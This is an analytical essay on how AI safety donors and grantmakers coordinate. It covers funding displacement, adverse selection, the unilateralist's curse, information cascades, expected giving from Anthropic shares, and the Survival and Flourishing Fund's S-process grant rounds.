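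Donors who know each other's plans can avoid both mistakes, but they still have to settle who pays. If Alice learns that Bob has decided to fund the favorite, she will fund her second choice, so Bob has a reason not to tell her. Agreeing to split the cost removes that reason. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment on GiveWell's post that donors who trusted each other's judgment could do even better by filling the gap and then choosing the next-best charity together.

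In a real case that year, a donor told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the donor's money toward its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million with or without the gift. If the donor had said nothing and given at the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. Telling GiveWell would therefore have raised d from 0 to 1. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, so that donors would still have a reason to share their plans.

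*Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (Jaag, 2026) models a public authority that treats its budget and all gifts as a single pot and spreads each new dollar across every service. A foundation that worked this way, and always wanted a certain project to have 5% of the pot, would cut its own grant by 95 cents for every dollar that others gave to the project. Few foundations could adjust that finely, if only because they don't hear about most small gifts. Publishing information about gifts can therefore increase displacement.

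Because of this risk, GiveWell had Good Ventures announce its grants before the December giving season instead of filling whatever gaps remained afterward, and it chose not to post frequent running totals. It promised, however, to tell donors when a charity had clearly received as much as it could use well. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, predicted that if Good Ventures filled the remaining gaps, small donors would take a few years to notice that their gifts made no difference and might then give to less effective charities.

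When a large funder decides how much to give a charity, it can consider whether its grant would lead small donors to give to worse options instead. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* includes an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, of why Good Ventures had not fully filled some charities' funding gaps. Good Ventures' money would have done slightly more good there, but small donors would have given somewhere worse, and he guessed that this loss outweighed the gain.

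Published totals help in other conditions. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two donors. One has $900 for three charities. The other has $100 for one of those three and for a fourth that only this donor supports. If both split their money evenly, the shared charity gets $350 and the fourth gets $50. If the second donor can see that the shared charity already has $300, they will give the whole $100 to the fourth instead. The paper proves that if charities publish what they receive, and donors with a regular budget respond to the totals from earlier rounds, the overall division converges on an efficient one without any central body.

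The proof assumes that each donor cares about the least-funded charity on their list, after adjusting for how much they value each one. Such donors gain nothing by holding back, because their satisfaction depends on the charities they neglect. Someone trying to reduce extinction risk probably cares about the total good done. Brandt and colleagues note that for donors who add up the value of each dollar, the only efficient choice in the same example is to give all $1,000 to the shared charity. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) observes that donors who act separately often fail to notice such common interests.

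Under the displacement formula, donors seem to do best by waiting until everyone else has decided, because d is then zero. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, calls this policy of being a donor of last resort "generally uncooperative and bad". He has no general rule for sharing costs, but says it is often clear who should pay because funders have different specialties.

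### Why a good project might still lack money

A project that looks excellent can lack funding because nobody has examined it, or because several funders have examined it and learned something bad about it. Adverse selection is the tendency for projects still seeking money to be worse than the whole group that originally sought it.

Suppose 100 projects need money and half of them are good. A well-informed fund examines 50 of them, 25 good and 25 bad, and funds 20 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. Of the 75 unfunded projects, 30 (40%) are good. But only 20% of the projects the fund rejected are good, compared with 50% of those it never examined. A donor can therefore judge an unfunded project much better by learning whether the fund examined it, even without hearing the fund's reasons.

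Funds often reject projects for reasons that a proposal wouldn't reveal. Linch, who worked part-time as a grantmaker for the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that when a project fits a fund's scope but is rejected, it is usually because the grantmakers doubt that the applicants suit the work. A fund can hardly publish such doubts about a named person. Linch also thought that if one grantmaker missed the very best projects, another would probably fund them, which makes d high for those projects and leaves fewer of them for anyone else to find.

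Stein-Perlman considers adverse selection "extremely important" and recommends asking the grantmakers who might know more. They can't always explain their view, because some of it is confidential or would take too long to share.

Avoiding bad projects may still matter less than finding outstanding ones. Stein-Perlman measures a project's value against a funder's bar. By this measure, finding a $1 million project worth ten times the bar, which nobody would otherwise have funded, adds $9 million in value. Approving a project of the same size at 1.5 times the bar, or rejecting one at half the bar, adds $500,000, one-eighteenth as much. Linch quotes a grantmaker who thought the best tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

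These are grantmakers' impressions, and the calculation assumes that a funder can recognize a project worth ten times the bar. A project that seems that good but is still unfunded after several funders have had the chance to consider it is the most likely to have a hidden problem. But if those funders were too short-staffed to evaluate it, its lack of funding is weak evidence about its quality, and a donor who waits for someone else's approval may miss the chance to fund it.

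### The unilateralist's curse

Adverse selection mostly wastes money. The danger is greater when a project could do harm, because one mistaken funder is enough for it to go ahead. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful project can go ahead this way even if everyone is well-intentioned and unbiased.

In their model, each funder's estimate of a project equals its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful project with a true value of −1 will look worthwhile to any one funder about 16% of the time. With N funders, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four funders and 93% for fifteen.

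Funders can reduce the risk by sharing their evidence. If they can't, each can require a higher estimate of a project's value before funding it. For projects whose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 with two funders and 1 with four. Funders can also decide by majority vote, which did almost as well as perfect knowledge in a simulation with five people. If every funder has a veto, the curse is reversed, and the most pessimistic funder can block a good project.

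Bostrom and his co-authors concede that mavericks have often been right, and that a rule against acting alone might not have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to such a rule, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform and that another reason to defer would mainly slow progress. One commenter suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", developing their own views but consulting others before important actions.

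Lewars, who runs a donor advisory business and acknowledges the conflict of interest, argues that the curse is no reason to prefer a single large AI safety funder. He expects fewer than fifteen comparable funders, and thinks that a handful who compare notes "are barely unilateralists at all", whereas no one can talk a lone funder out of a mistake. His argument depends on the funders comparing notes, because having fewer than fifteen offers little protection in the model. Even four have a 50% chance of backing the harmful project.

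A funder acting alone can also miss good projects. Coefficient Giving has said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants for technical safety work while Coefficient was slow to expand in that area. The curse is a good reason to check with others before funding a project that might do serious damage, but a much weaker reason when the worst outcome is a wasted grant.

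### When reviews repeat one another

Comparing notes also has a problem. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each reviewer's private impression is right two times in three. If two reviewers judge a project independently, the chance that both are right is 4/9 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/9, so when both approve a project, they are wrong 20% of the time.

A third reviewer then reads the two approvals and gets a bad impression of the project. The approvals make the odds 4 to 1 that it is good, and the bad impression halves them to 2 to 1, so the third reviewer should still approve it. A fourth reviewer who understands this learns nothing from the third approval and starts from the same 4-to-1 odds, as does everyone who comes later. A project could collect 50 approvals that rest on two people's evidence and still have a 20% chance of being bad.

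This is an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, observed cascades in most rounds where the early choices matched.

How much later donors learn depends on what reviewers share. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory. In its basic version, the second reviewer sees the first verdict and tosses a coin if it conflicts with their own impression. If each reviewer's own impression is right two times in three, the final consensus is right 71% of the time, only slightly better than the 67% for one reviewer working alone. If reviewers trust their own impression instead of tossing a coin, the figure rises to 80%. If everyone publishes the evidence behind their verdict, it approaches 100% as reviews accumulate.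 In the coin-toss version, sharing only verdicts always achieves less than half of the possible improvement over a single reviewer, however accurate the reviewers are.

A slightly better-informed reviewer can make the consensus worse by going first. The second reviewer defers to them, everyone else follows, and the consensus reflects only one person's evidence. Judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, dealt with this by voting in reverse order of seniority.

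The rating scale also affects whether a cascade forms. A reviewer who can pick any number from 0 to 100 usually reveals something about their own evidence, which prevents a cascade. Adding a middle option to "good" and "bad" can make a cascade more likely. If reviewers lose more for larger errors, a cautious first reviewer may choose the middle regardless of what they found, so later readers learn nothing from that rating.

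Cascades are at least easy to break. Because everyone knows that the consensus rests on little evidence, one new fact can reverse it. Real grantmakers also talk to each other and revisit their decisions, so they can recover information that the reviewers in the model lose. But two real reviewers may have relied on the same reference, in which case their agreement is worth little more than one opinion.

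### When applicants know the criteria

Applicants respond to what funders look for. The facts that determine d are especially easy to distort, because the applicant supplies most of them. If the lab in the first example hid its pending applications and persuaded the donor that d was 0.1 instead of 0.8, a gift worth 2.6 would appear to be worth 4.7.

If a donor favors groups with little runway, even honest applicants may keep less in reserve or ask later. Stein-Perlman warns funders not to reward people for holding back an opportunity until it becomes urgent, and recommends giving up a little value to be harder to exploit. A donor can ask for bank balances and check pending applications with the other funders. A theory of impact is harder to check, and publishing a scoring guide for it may teach applicants what to write without improving their plans.

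### When sharing should help

Sharing information should help funders most when several of them are already considering the same project. By sharing their plans, commitments and pending applications, they can avoid funding it twice or leaving a gap unfilled. When nobody has examined a project, funders have little to tell each other about it, and a public listing or a wider search should help more.

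Funders with similar priorities can benefit just from knowing each other's plans. But in the models, if their second choices differ, some conceal their plans or wait unless they also agree on who pays. Information about a project's possible harm is worth sharing even among funders who agree on little else, because any one of them could make the project happen.

Evaluators should write down their own judgment of a project before seeing anyone else's, then share the evidence behind it. If funders share only their verdicts, donations are likely to concentrate on projects that were endorsed early. Two equally good projects could then raise very different amounts because of who happened to review them first.

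## What donors, grantmakers and applicants report

The displacement formula shows which facts a donor needs, but people in the field have to find those facts. Their accounts come from posts, comments and interviews, because no one appears to have surveyed AI safety donors or applicants. Most of these people also had something to gain. They are more reliable about what they saw themselves, such as a good proposal that nobody had time to evaluate, than about how common such cases are. People who gave up on applying or donating rarely write about it.

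The fullest account is *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), which Julian Hazell wrote after two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. Hazell wanted to persuade more people to take up the job, and was about to start at another funder, the Astralis Foundation.

### What people find hard to learn

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka as saying that information about possible grantees is scattered across the internet, and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organization could use. Habryka has helped distribute more than $150 million through several grant programs, but he was also launching Lightcone Commons to address these problems, and it keeps 3% of the money it handles to run the process.

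Other donors can't learn much about a project even from a rejection. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. An applicant rejected for this reason, or a donor who learns of the rejection later, may take it as a judgment on the project. In the earlier example, 20% of the projects a fund had rejected were good, against 50% of those it had never examined. If half of the fund's rejections came from lack of time, and those projects were as likely to be good as the unexamined ones, 35% of its rejected projects would be good. A donor who knew the reason for each rejection could reconsider the projects that were rejected for lack of time.

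A grantmaker's track record can also be hard to check. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and tells prospective grantmakers to ask for more evidence in person. The main example he can give is MATS, which received its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first program had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. This shows that an unpromising-looking grant can work out very well, but a funder choosing its own examples will naturally pick successes. To judge the strategy, a donor would also need to know how many similar grants failed.

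Information can be hard to pass on even within a foundation. A grant may seem obviously worthwhile to someone who has spent months studying a subfield, but not to the chief executive who has to approve it, so Hazell spent much of his effort making the case for grants to senior colleagues. He also found that spending a week on an area nobody had properly investigated could turn up exciting opportunities, even at a foundation that had been making grants for a decade.

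In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Habryka argued that GiveWell had won Dustin Moskovitz's trust partly by publishing its reasoning in enough detail for donors to follow. He thinks Coefficient has largely stopped doing this, and that Longview relies on personal trust instead. Habryka's platform competes with both for donors. His claim about Coefficient is too strong, since it still publishes its priorities and some of its thinking, but these documents seldom explain why one project got funding and another didn't.

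Better information can change a donor's mind about past gifts. Zach Stein-Perlman reports in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that almost all of his friends who know a lot about donating regret the donations they made until recently. His friends aren't a representative sample, and they may later regret this year's gifts too. He suggests that someone who expects to give $10 million next year might do well to spend $1 million now on reducing their uncertainty. That research is worth funding if it makes the $10 million do at least 10% more good, assuming the $1 million would otherwise have done as much good per dollar as the rest.

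Rich newcomers also have trouble deciding whom to trust. Habryka says they usually can't imagine handing most of their wealth to a stranger, so they turn to someone they already know well. That person may know nothing about AI safety. Mowshowitz adds that wise donors will worry about what happens to their friendships and conversations once people know they have money to give away.

*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes a WhatsApp group where someone asked for recommendations to pass on to employees of the AI company Anthropic. Everyone in the chat, including the post's author, sent their own charity, fund or pet project, and many of the suggestions plainly didn't fit the request. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* treats this as a collective action problem, in which each organization may gain by pitching to staff directly, but staff will stop listening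 if every organization does this.

People who give less receive fewer pitches, but also less help. *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* reports that its author, a donor, knew of no service for people giving about $20,000 to $100,000 a year. Those amounts are too small to pay for the kind of research Longview does, but large enough to make careful choices worthwhile.

Some applicants also find the funding process difficult. In *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, Terri Clark (2026), an outsider, describes applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for money to build a local server for AI. Clark nearly dropped out three times before any evaluator saw the proposal. Chen, who knows the field well and has applied on behalf of two organizations, calls the fund's application the most complicated he has seen. Since both of them struggled, unfamiliarity probably doesn't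 fully explain the difficulty. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman, an evaluator in the 2026 round, calls the process slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators.

### Whether money, evaluators or good projects are scarce

Suppose donors are willing to give $1 billion in a year, grantmakers have time to investigate $600 million worth of grants, and good projects could use $800 million. Then only $600 million can go to good projects that grantmakers have investigated. Another rich donor wouldn't raise that total, but more grantmakers could raise it to $800 million. Raising it further would require more good projects.

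Hazell thinks AI safety is short of grantmakers. He estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including program leaders and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If the 30 to 60 range is right, Manifund's forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026 works out to between $31 million and $62 million per full-time grantmaker.

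The growth of Coefficient's technical safety team supports his view. The team roughly tripled its headcount in a year, its grants grew almost as much, and it judged that they did about as much good per dollar as before. If it had been running out of good projects, the extra grants should have been worse. But the team was assessing its own grants, and the field was growing at the same time.

A reader asked Hazell why funders don't investigate less carefully. He replied in *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* that a manager can review a researcher's work before it has any effect, while a grantmaker's bad decision does more damage and is harder for a busy manager to check. He says funders are therefore slow to hire grantmakers and to let new ones work independently. He concedes that Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

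Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy), agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back. But when his team looked for what it had been missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects that were ready for money. Chen also expects projects to become the scarce resource. When young people tell him they want to help spend the coming wealth, he advises them to start something that could use it. (Chen was launching an incubator for new software projects, so he was looking for founders himself.)

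Hazell answers that grantmakers can create some of the missing projects, as Coefficient does when it recruits founders. He also thinks donors will give more if they can rely on skilled people to find good grants. If he is right about both, hiring grantmakers would also increase the supply of projects and money, raising all three limits in the example.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, has seen more good work than his funders could pay for. He has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, and in 2021 he saw few great opportunities and could recommend enough money for all of them. *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) describes "an embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications and better ones. In July 2026, he said he would have been happy to see his latest choices receive "vastly more money" than the round had. He was about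 to become an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, where evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, but he had been describing the same trend since 2024.

By contrast, the funder Anton Makiievskyi said earlier the same month that there seemed to be too much funding and "not enough great applicants". *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) had announced a round of small grants that Makiievskyi was paying for. A volunteer with a full-time job replied that $5,000 would be of no use to them, but that they would quit to work on AI safety if funders together pledged enough to live on. Makiievskyi answered that, given the surplus of funding, someone would probably fund the whole amount if the application was good.

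He wrote this a week before the round's priority deadline, so he can't have seen all the applications, and he had an interest in attracting more. Brooks, who built the site, had also just written that small grants get the least attention from existing funders.

Mowshowitz and Makiievskyi can both be right because they were looking at grants of different sizes. Makiievskyi's round offered $5,000 to $50,000 per application. Apart from $100,000 set aside for commenters to distribute, it had enough money for 18 to 180 grants. Grants in the main Survival and Flourishing Fund round that year averaged about $550,000, and many went to organizations that wanted to expand.

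Suppose 20 established organizations could each use another $2 million, and 20 excellent newcomers each need $30,000. The organizations could use $40 million in total, while the newcomers need only $600,000, less than the budget of Makiievskyi's round. An evaluator for the large round would report a shortage of money, while the funder of the small round would report a shortage of applicants. The small round's spare money could do very little for the organizations, because each grant is limited to $50,000.

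Newcomers are also harder to judge. A group with several years of results can show a donor what it did with its last million dollars, while someone changing careers may have little more than a plan. Some of the applicants who didn't seem great to Makiievskyi might have seemed better to someone who knew them.

A single grant program can be short of both evaluators and money. The blogger Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, for projects in AI and many other fields. Some good ideas weren't funded because the evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable, and others because there wasn't enough money.

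The most useful information depends on whether money, evaluators or good projects are scarce. If money is scarce, a donor needs to know which of several good organizations would do the most with the next dollar. If evaluators are scarce, funders can save time by sharing their reviews. Neither kind of information helps much if good projects don't exist yet, although a public statement of what funders want might prompt someone to start one.

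### Money expected from AI companies' shares

Gifts of shares in AI companies could soon make money much less scarce. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, published in May, Nan Ransohoff (2026), who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that hundreds of billions of philanthropic dollars would soon be available to spend. She put intended extra giving at $37 billion or more a year across all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double Manifund's expected total for 2026. The field would then need another 30 to 60 grantmakers, or each existing one would have to handle twice as much money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* is a conversation between two veterans of Bay Area philanthropy, and its introduction predicts that money will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

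Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Most of the large sums reported since then are promises. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, covers the founders' pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarizes estimates by the technology site TechCrunch, and Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) draws on the company's prospectus. The amounts in the table are based on different share prices and may overlap, so they can't be added together.

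| Money | Amount | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Promised | KSL |
| Staff pledges | About $23 billion | Promised | UA.News |
| Company match for staff pledges | About $53 billion | Shares reserved | UA.News |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Shares assigned to the fund | UA.News |
| Company match for staff gifts in August 2026 | About $2 billion | Shares given in October | Protos |
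| Research on how AI affects workers | $200 million | Committed by the Public Benefit Fund | UA.News |
| Gift to the city of San Francisco | $50 million | Donated by Anthropic | UA.News |

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match staff pledges made before September 30, so each $10 change in the share price moves the value of those shares by about $5.5 billion.

Anthropic and its staff have already given some shares away. The company matches donations of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for people whose job offers came on or after May 17, 2024. It used about 28 million shares to match the August gifts, so staff must have donated between 9 million and 28 million. Including the match, shares worth roughly $2.7 billion to $4 billion had gone to charity by October.

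Donors can give money to charity long before any project receives it. Many use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets them give shares now, take the tax deduction, and recommend grants later. US law sets no deadline for those recommendations. One donation adviser, relying partly on private information, estimated that Anthropic staff's donor-advised funds sold about $250 million of the company's shares in the spring of 2026. Staff could grant that cash quickly, but it is a small fraction of the sums reported in headlines. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

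The only two gifts in the table that have gone beyond shares are for research on workers and for San Francisco, not for AI safety. Neither KSL nor UA.News names an AI safety grant paid for with staff shares, but there may have been some, since donors can recommend grants from these accounts without announcing them. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organizations linked to effective altruism.

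The OpenAI Foundation has a similar gap between wealth and spending. Ransohoff valued the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May, and by late September it had paid out less than 0.1% of that.

Charities remember the collapse of the FTX Future Fund and are cautious about counting on the new money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says Anthropic is different because it earns real revenue and because, even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody could reclaim past donations of legitimately earned shares the way Future Fund grants were reclaimed. Future gifts would still shrink if the share price fell. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that groups linked to effective altruism have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

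New donors could also change which work gets money. Individuals can pay for lobbying and political campaigns more freely than foundations. But donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price might be reluctant to fund campaigns against AI companies. Some advocates therefore expect most of the money to go to technical research and fear that it will crowd out other approaches.

### Whether funders should score applications

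In 2025, the former head of an AI policy advocacy group criticized the major funders for choosing grantees too informally. The critic had previously spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States, each with a written scoring guide. A housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges rated whatever could not be measured simply, and the organizers averaged their ratings and published the results.

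According to the critic, the five largest AI safety funders use nothing like this for most AI governance applications. The critic sent them a draft a week before publication, and some suggested corrections, none of which changed this conclusion. The critic headed a group that depended on such funders and had an obvious grievance, but complained specifically that the group had never learned how many bills it should have helped to edit for $2 million, or how often it should have met congressional officials. With clear targets, the group might have changed its work or declined the money.

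The larger worry is bias, because a grantmaker who doesn't have to connect a decision to written criteria may choose whatever feels familiar. The critic counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on the funders' teams, which might explain why research groups received so much of the money. Grantmakers also can't easily learn from their mistakes, because they may never see how a policy paper affected the risk of catastrophe. Someone who funds malaria control, by contrast, can see whether fewer people catch malaria.

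The claim about criteria is a little too sweeping, since Coefficient's governance call did list criteria. But a list doesn't show how much each one counts, and Coefficient also makes many grants outside its public calls.

Hazell's account suggests why grantmakers might resist a points system. They have to judge whether a team will succeed, as well as whether its plan makes sense on paper. They also change proposals, by asking for a different budget or making the second half of a grant depend on results, whereas a points system is best suited to comparing finished applications. One evaluator for ACX Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund argues that knowing an applicant to be trustworthy is much stronger evidence than anything in a short application, and that grantmakers would be wrong to ignore it.

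MATS in 2019 would probably have scored badly on staff and track record. But relying on personal knowledge favors people whom grantmakers already know, and an outsider like Clark can't gain that advantage by writing a better proposal.

The lack of visible results weakens both sides' arguments. In the homelessness competitions, points were mostly awarded for things that officials could count. For AI governance, someone would have to guess the value of a meeting with a senator relative to a research paper. A scoring guide would reduce favoritism by making grantmakers apply the same guess to everyone, but the guess could still be wrong.

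The critic's proposal allows for much of this. Grantmakers would set weights and add up the points, but could overrule the total if they wrote down why. This would take extra time, which grantmakers say they lack, but colleagues and other funders could check the written explanations. A funder could try it on 50 applications, scoring them before any discussion, and see how often the staff's choices differed from the scores.

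## Grant rounds in which funders share evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks its evaluators for numbers, as the critic of informal grantmaking wanted, but doesn't give them a points system. They estimate how much good each project would do with its next dollar, and software turns the estimates into proposed grants. The fund calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Lightcone Commons, which opened in the summer of 2026, offers a version of it to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

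### From value curves to grants

An evaluator starts by drawing a marginal value curve for each project. The curve normally slopes downward. Suppose Dana is evaluating three projects. The table shows how she values each successive $100,000, in units of good per dollar.

| Project | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Think tank | 7 | 5 | 3 |
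| Training course | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If Dana has $300,000 to allocate, the software gives the first $100,000 to the lab, because 10 is the highest number in the table. The next $100,000 goes to the think tank (7), and the last goes to the lab again (6). The training course gets nothing. With smooth curves, the software in effect lowers a cutoff until the money runs out, and each project gets money until its curve meets the cutoff.

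Several evaluators do this together, taking turns to give to the remaining opportunity they value most. Each evaluator's curves account for what the others have given. If a second evaluator, Eli, has already given the lab $100,000, the lab's next dollar is worth only 6 to Dana. Her $300,000 then goes to the think tank at 7, the lab at 6 and the think tank again at 5. The lab ends up with $200,000 with or without Eli's grant, so the grant in effect moves $100,000 of Dana's money from the lab to the think tank.

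Evaluators discuss the projects and revise their curves during the round. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, every evaluator has to at least skim every application, and at least one investigates each application and writes notes on it.

The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators. For example, a funder might value the first and second million dollars allocated by Dana at 9 and 6, and those allocated by Eli at 7 and 4. If the funder has $3 million, Dana allocates $2 million and Eli $1 million. The software can simulate many such divisions, so the funder can see which grants would result from trusting Eli more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that Jaan Tallinn, the only funder in that round, could adjust the final amounts himself.

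### Why one enthusiast is enough

Suppose three evaluators have $100,000 each, and four projects each need $100,000. Each evaluator has a different favorite among the first three projects, rating it 9 and the other two 1. All three rate the fourth project 6. Each evaluator funds their favorite, so the fourth project gets nothing. A committee that ranked projects by average rating would have funded the fourth project first, because it averages 6 and the others average about 3.7.

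This suits a field where the best project may look good only to someone who knows the subject. But a bad project can also get funded because one evaluator is mistakenly enthusiastic about it, which is a mild form of the unilateralist's curse. The other evaluators can argue against the project, and the funder can give less weight to the evaluator who likes it.

In 2025, the fund partly offset this tendency by adding a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were an average of everyone else's. The twelve human evaluators were divided into three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, three were in the Freedom Track, for finding ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three were in the Fairness Track, for finding ways to use AI to help people with little power.

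The simulated evaluator allocated $3.58 million of the $34.33 million the fund recommended. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI and $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Grants like these are to be expected when many evaluators think fairly well of a project but few rank it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, received $1.6 million, with all but $46,000 coming from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated evaluator.

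The published list has 88 recommendations, 30 of which were supported by only one track. Most tracks had only three evaluators, so some of these projects may have been supported by just one person, but the list doesn't show individual evaluators' support.

### Speculation Grants

Evaluators seldom see an application unless the project has already received a Speculation Grant, the smaller early payment for applicants who can't wait. Every application automatically includes a request for one. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers selects the "speculators" who award these grants. The money usually arrives within a month of approval. Approval also guarantees the project a place in the main round if it comes no later than two weeks after the application deadline.

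The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95% of the applications its evaluators considered in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Evaluators can add a project without one, but rarely do. The 95% figure excludes applications that never reached the evaluators, so it doesn't show how hard Speculation Grants are to get. An unknown applicant's first hurdle is to interest one of the speculators who award these grants, some of whom are anonymous.

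The early money counts toward the final amount. If the evaluators recommend $200,000 for a project that has already received $50,000, it gets another $150,000. In 2025, speculators paid out $6.15 million of the recommended total before the round ended, a large benefit for groups that might otherwise wait six to eight months.

Speculators sometimes give a project more than the evaluators later recommend. The Center for AI Safety received about $434,000 in Speculation Grants in 2025, and the evaluators then recommended $289,000. The fund put the excess across all such cases at $0.59 million, less than 2% of the money it expected to distribute. But seven projects on the published list account for all of that, so the figure appears to leave out the clearest disagreements, which would be projects that got a Speculation Grant and no recommendation at all.

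The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, which the funder pays only if the project raises money elsewhere. They made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the recommendations. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted a pledge by counting the good that the outside money would do. If the funder pledges $1 for every $2 from other donors, each pledged dollar seems to bring the project $3. But if three-quarters of the outside money would have come anyway, the pledged dollar adds only $1.50.

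Lightcone Commons has dropped the automatic boost and lets evaluators decide what a match is worth. A past applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund who had received a matching pledge welcomed the change, because much matching money "isn't really counterfactual".

### Who steered the money in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million. The Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million, although the fund had expected it to allocate $2 million to $4 million.

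The Freedom Track received about ten times its planned budget, partly because the whole round grew. Its three evaluators may also have persuaded the funders to give it more. The call for applications named Tallinn as the only funder and estimated $14 million to $28 million for the three tracks together. At the midpoints of the estimates, the Freedom Track would have received $3 million of $21 million, or one-seventh. One-seventh of the round's eventual $63.13 million is about $9 million. By this calculation, the larger round accounts for $6 million of the increase, and the growth in the track's share to 49% accounts for the other $22 million.

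The totals are also consistent with all of Moskovitz's money having followed the Freedom Track, but this seems unlikely. Tallinn would then have contributed only $2.19 million to the track, within the original estimate of $2 million to $4 million, and would have almost stopped relying on it. A year earlier, in 2025, the track allocated $13.99 million, or 41% of the round, against the same estimate and with no money from Moskovitz.

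In 2025, the Freedom Track allocated far more than estimated without a new funder, but this doesn't show that the evaluators changed Tallinn's mind. In the S-process, the funder's curves determine how much each evaluator allocates, so Tallinn must have decided that further dollars through the Freedom Track were worth more than further dollars elsewhere. He might have been impressed by the evaluators' work during the round or trusted them before it began. Comparing his curves from before and after the discussions would help distinguish these explanations.

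The two funders clearly behaved differently in 2026. Tallinn gave 54% of their combined total but paid only 18% of the grant for the Agent Foundations Field Network's technical research. Moskovitz must have valued that project, or the evaluators who recommended it, more highly at the margin than Tallinn did. One grant can't show whether this was a general pattern.

A track's total also overstates how much its evaluators changed the funding each project received. When Eli gave money to the lab in the earlier example, Dana moved hers to the think tank, and the lab's total stayed the same. Something similar probably happened in the real round. Of the $13.99 million that the Freedom Track allocated in 2025, about $1.8 million went to projects that no other track and no average evaluator supported. The other 87% went to projects that had some support elsewhere, and other evaluators might have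 given them more if the Freedom Track hadn't funded them.

In some cases that support was slight. Principles of Intelligence, a research nonprofit, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. The Main Track's evaluators may have thought the group had little use for money, or they may have stopped because the Freedom Track had already given it so much. The amounts would be the same either way. Since the software is designed to simulate different ways of delegating money, the fund could rerun a round without one track and publish which grants changed. This would estimate a track's influence much better than the total it gave, though it would miss what the evaluators learned from talking to one another.

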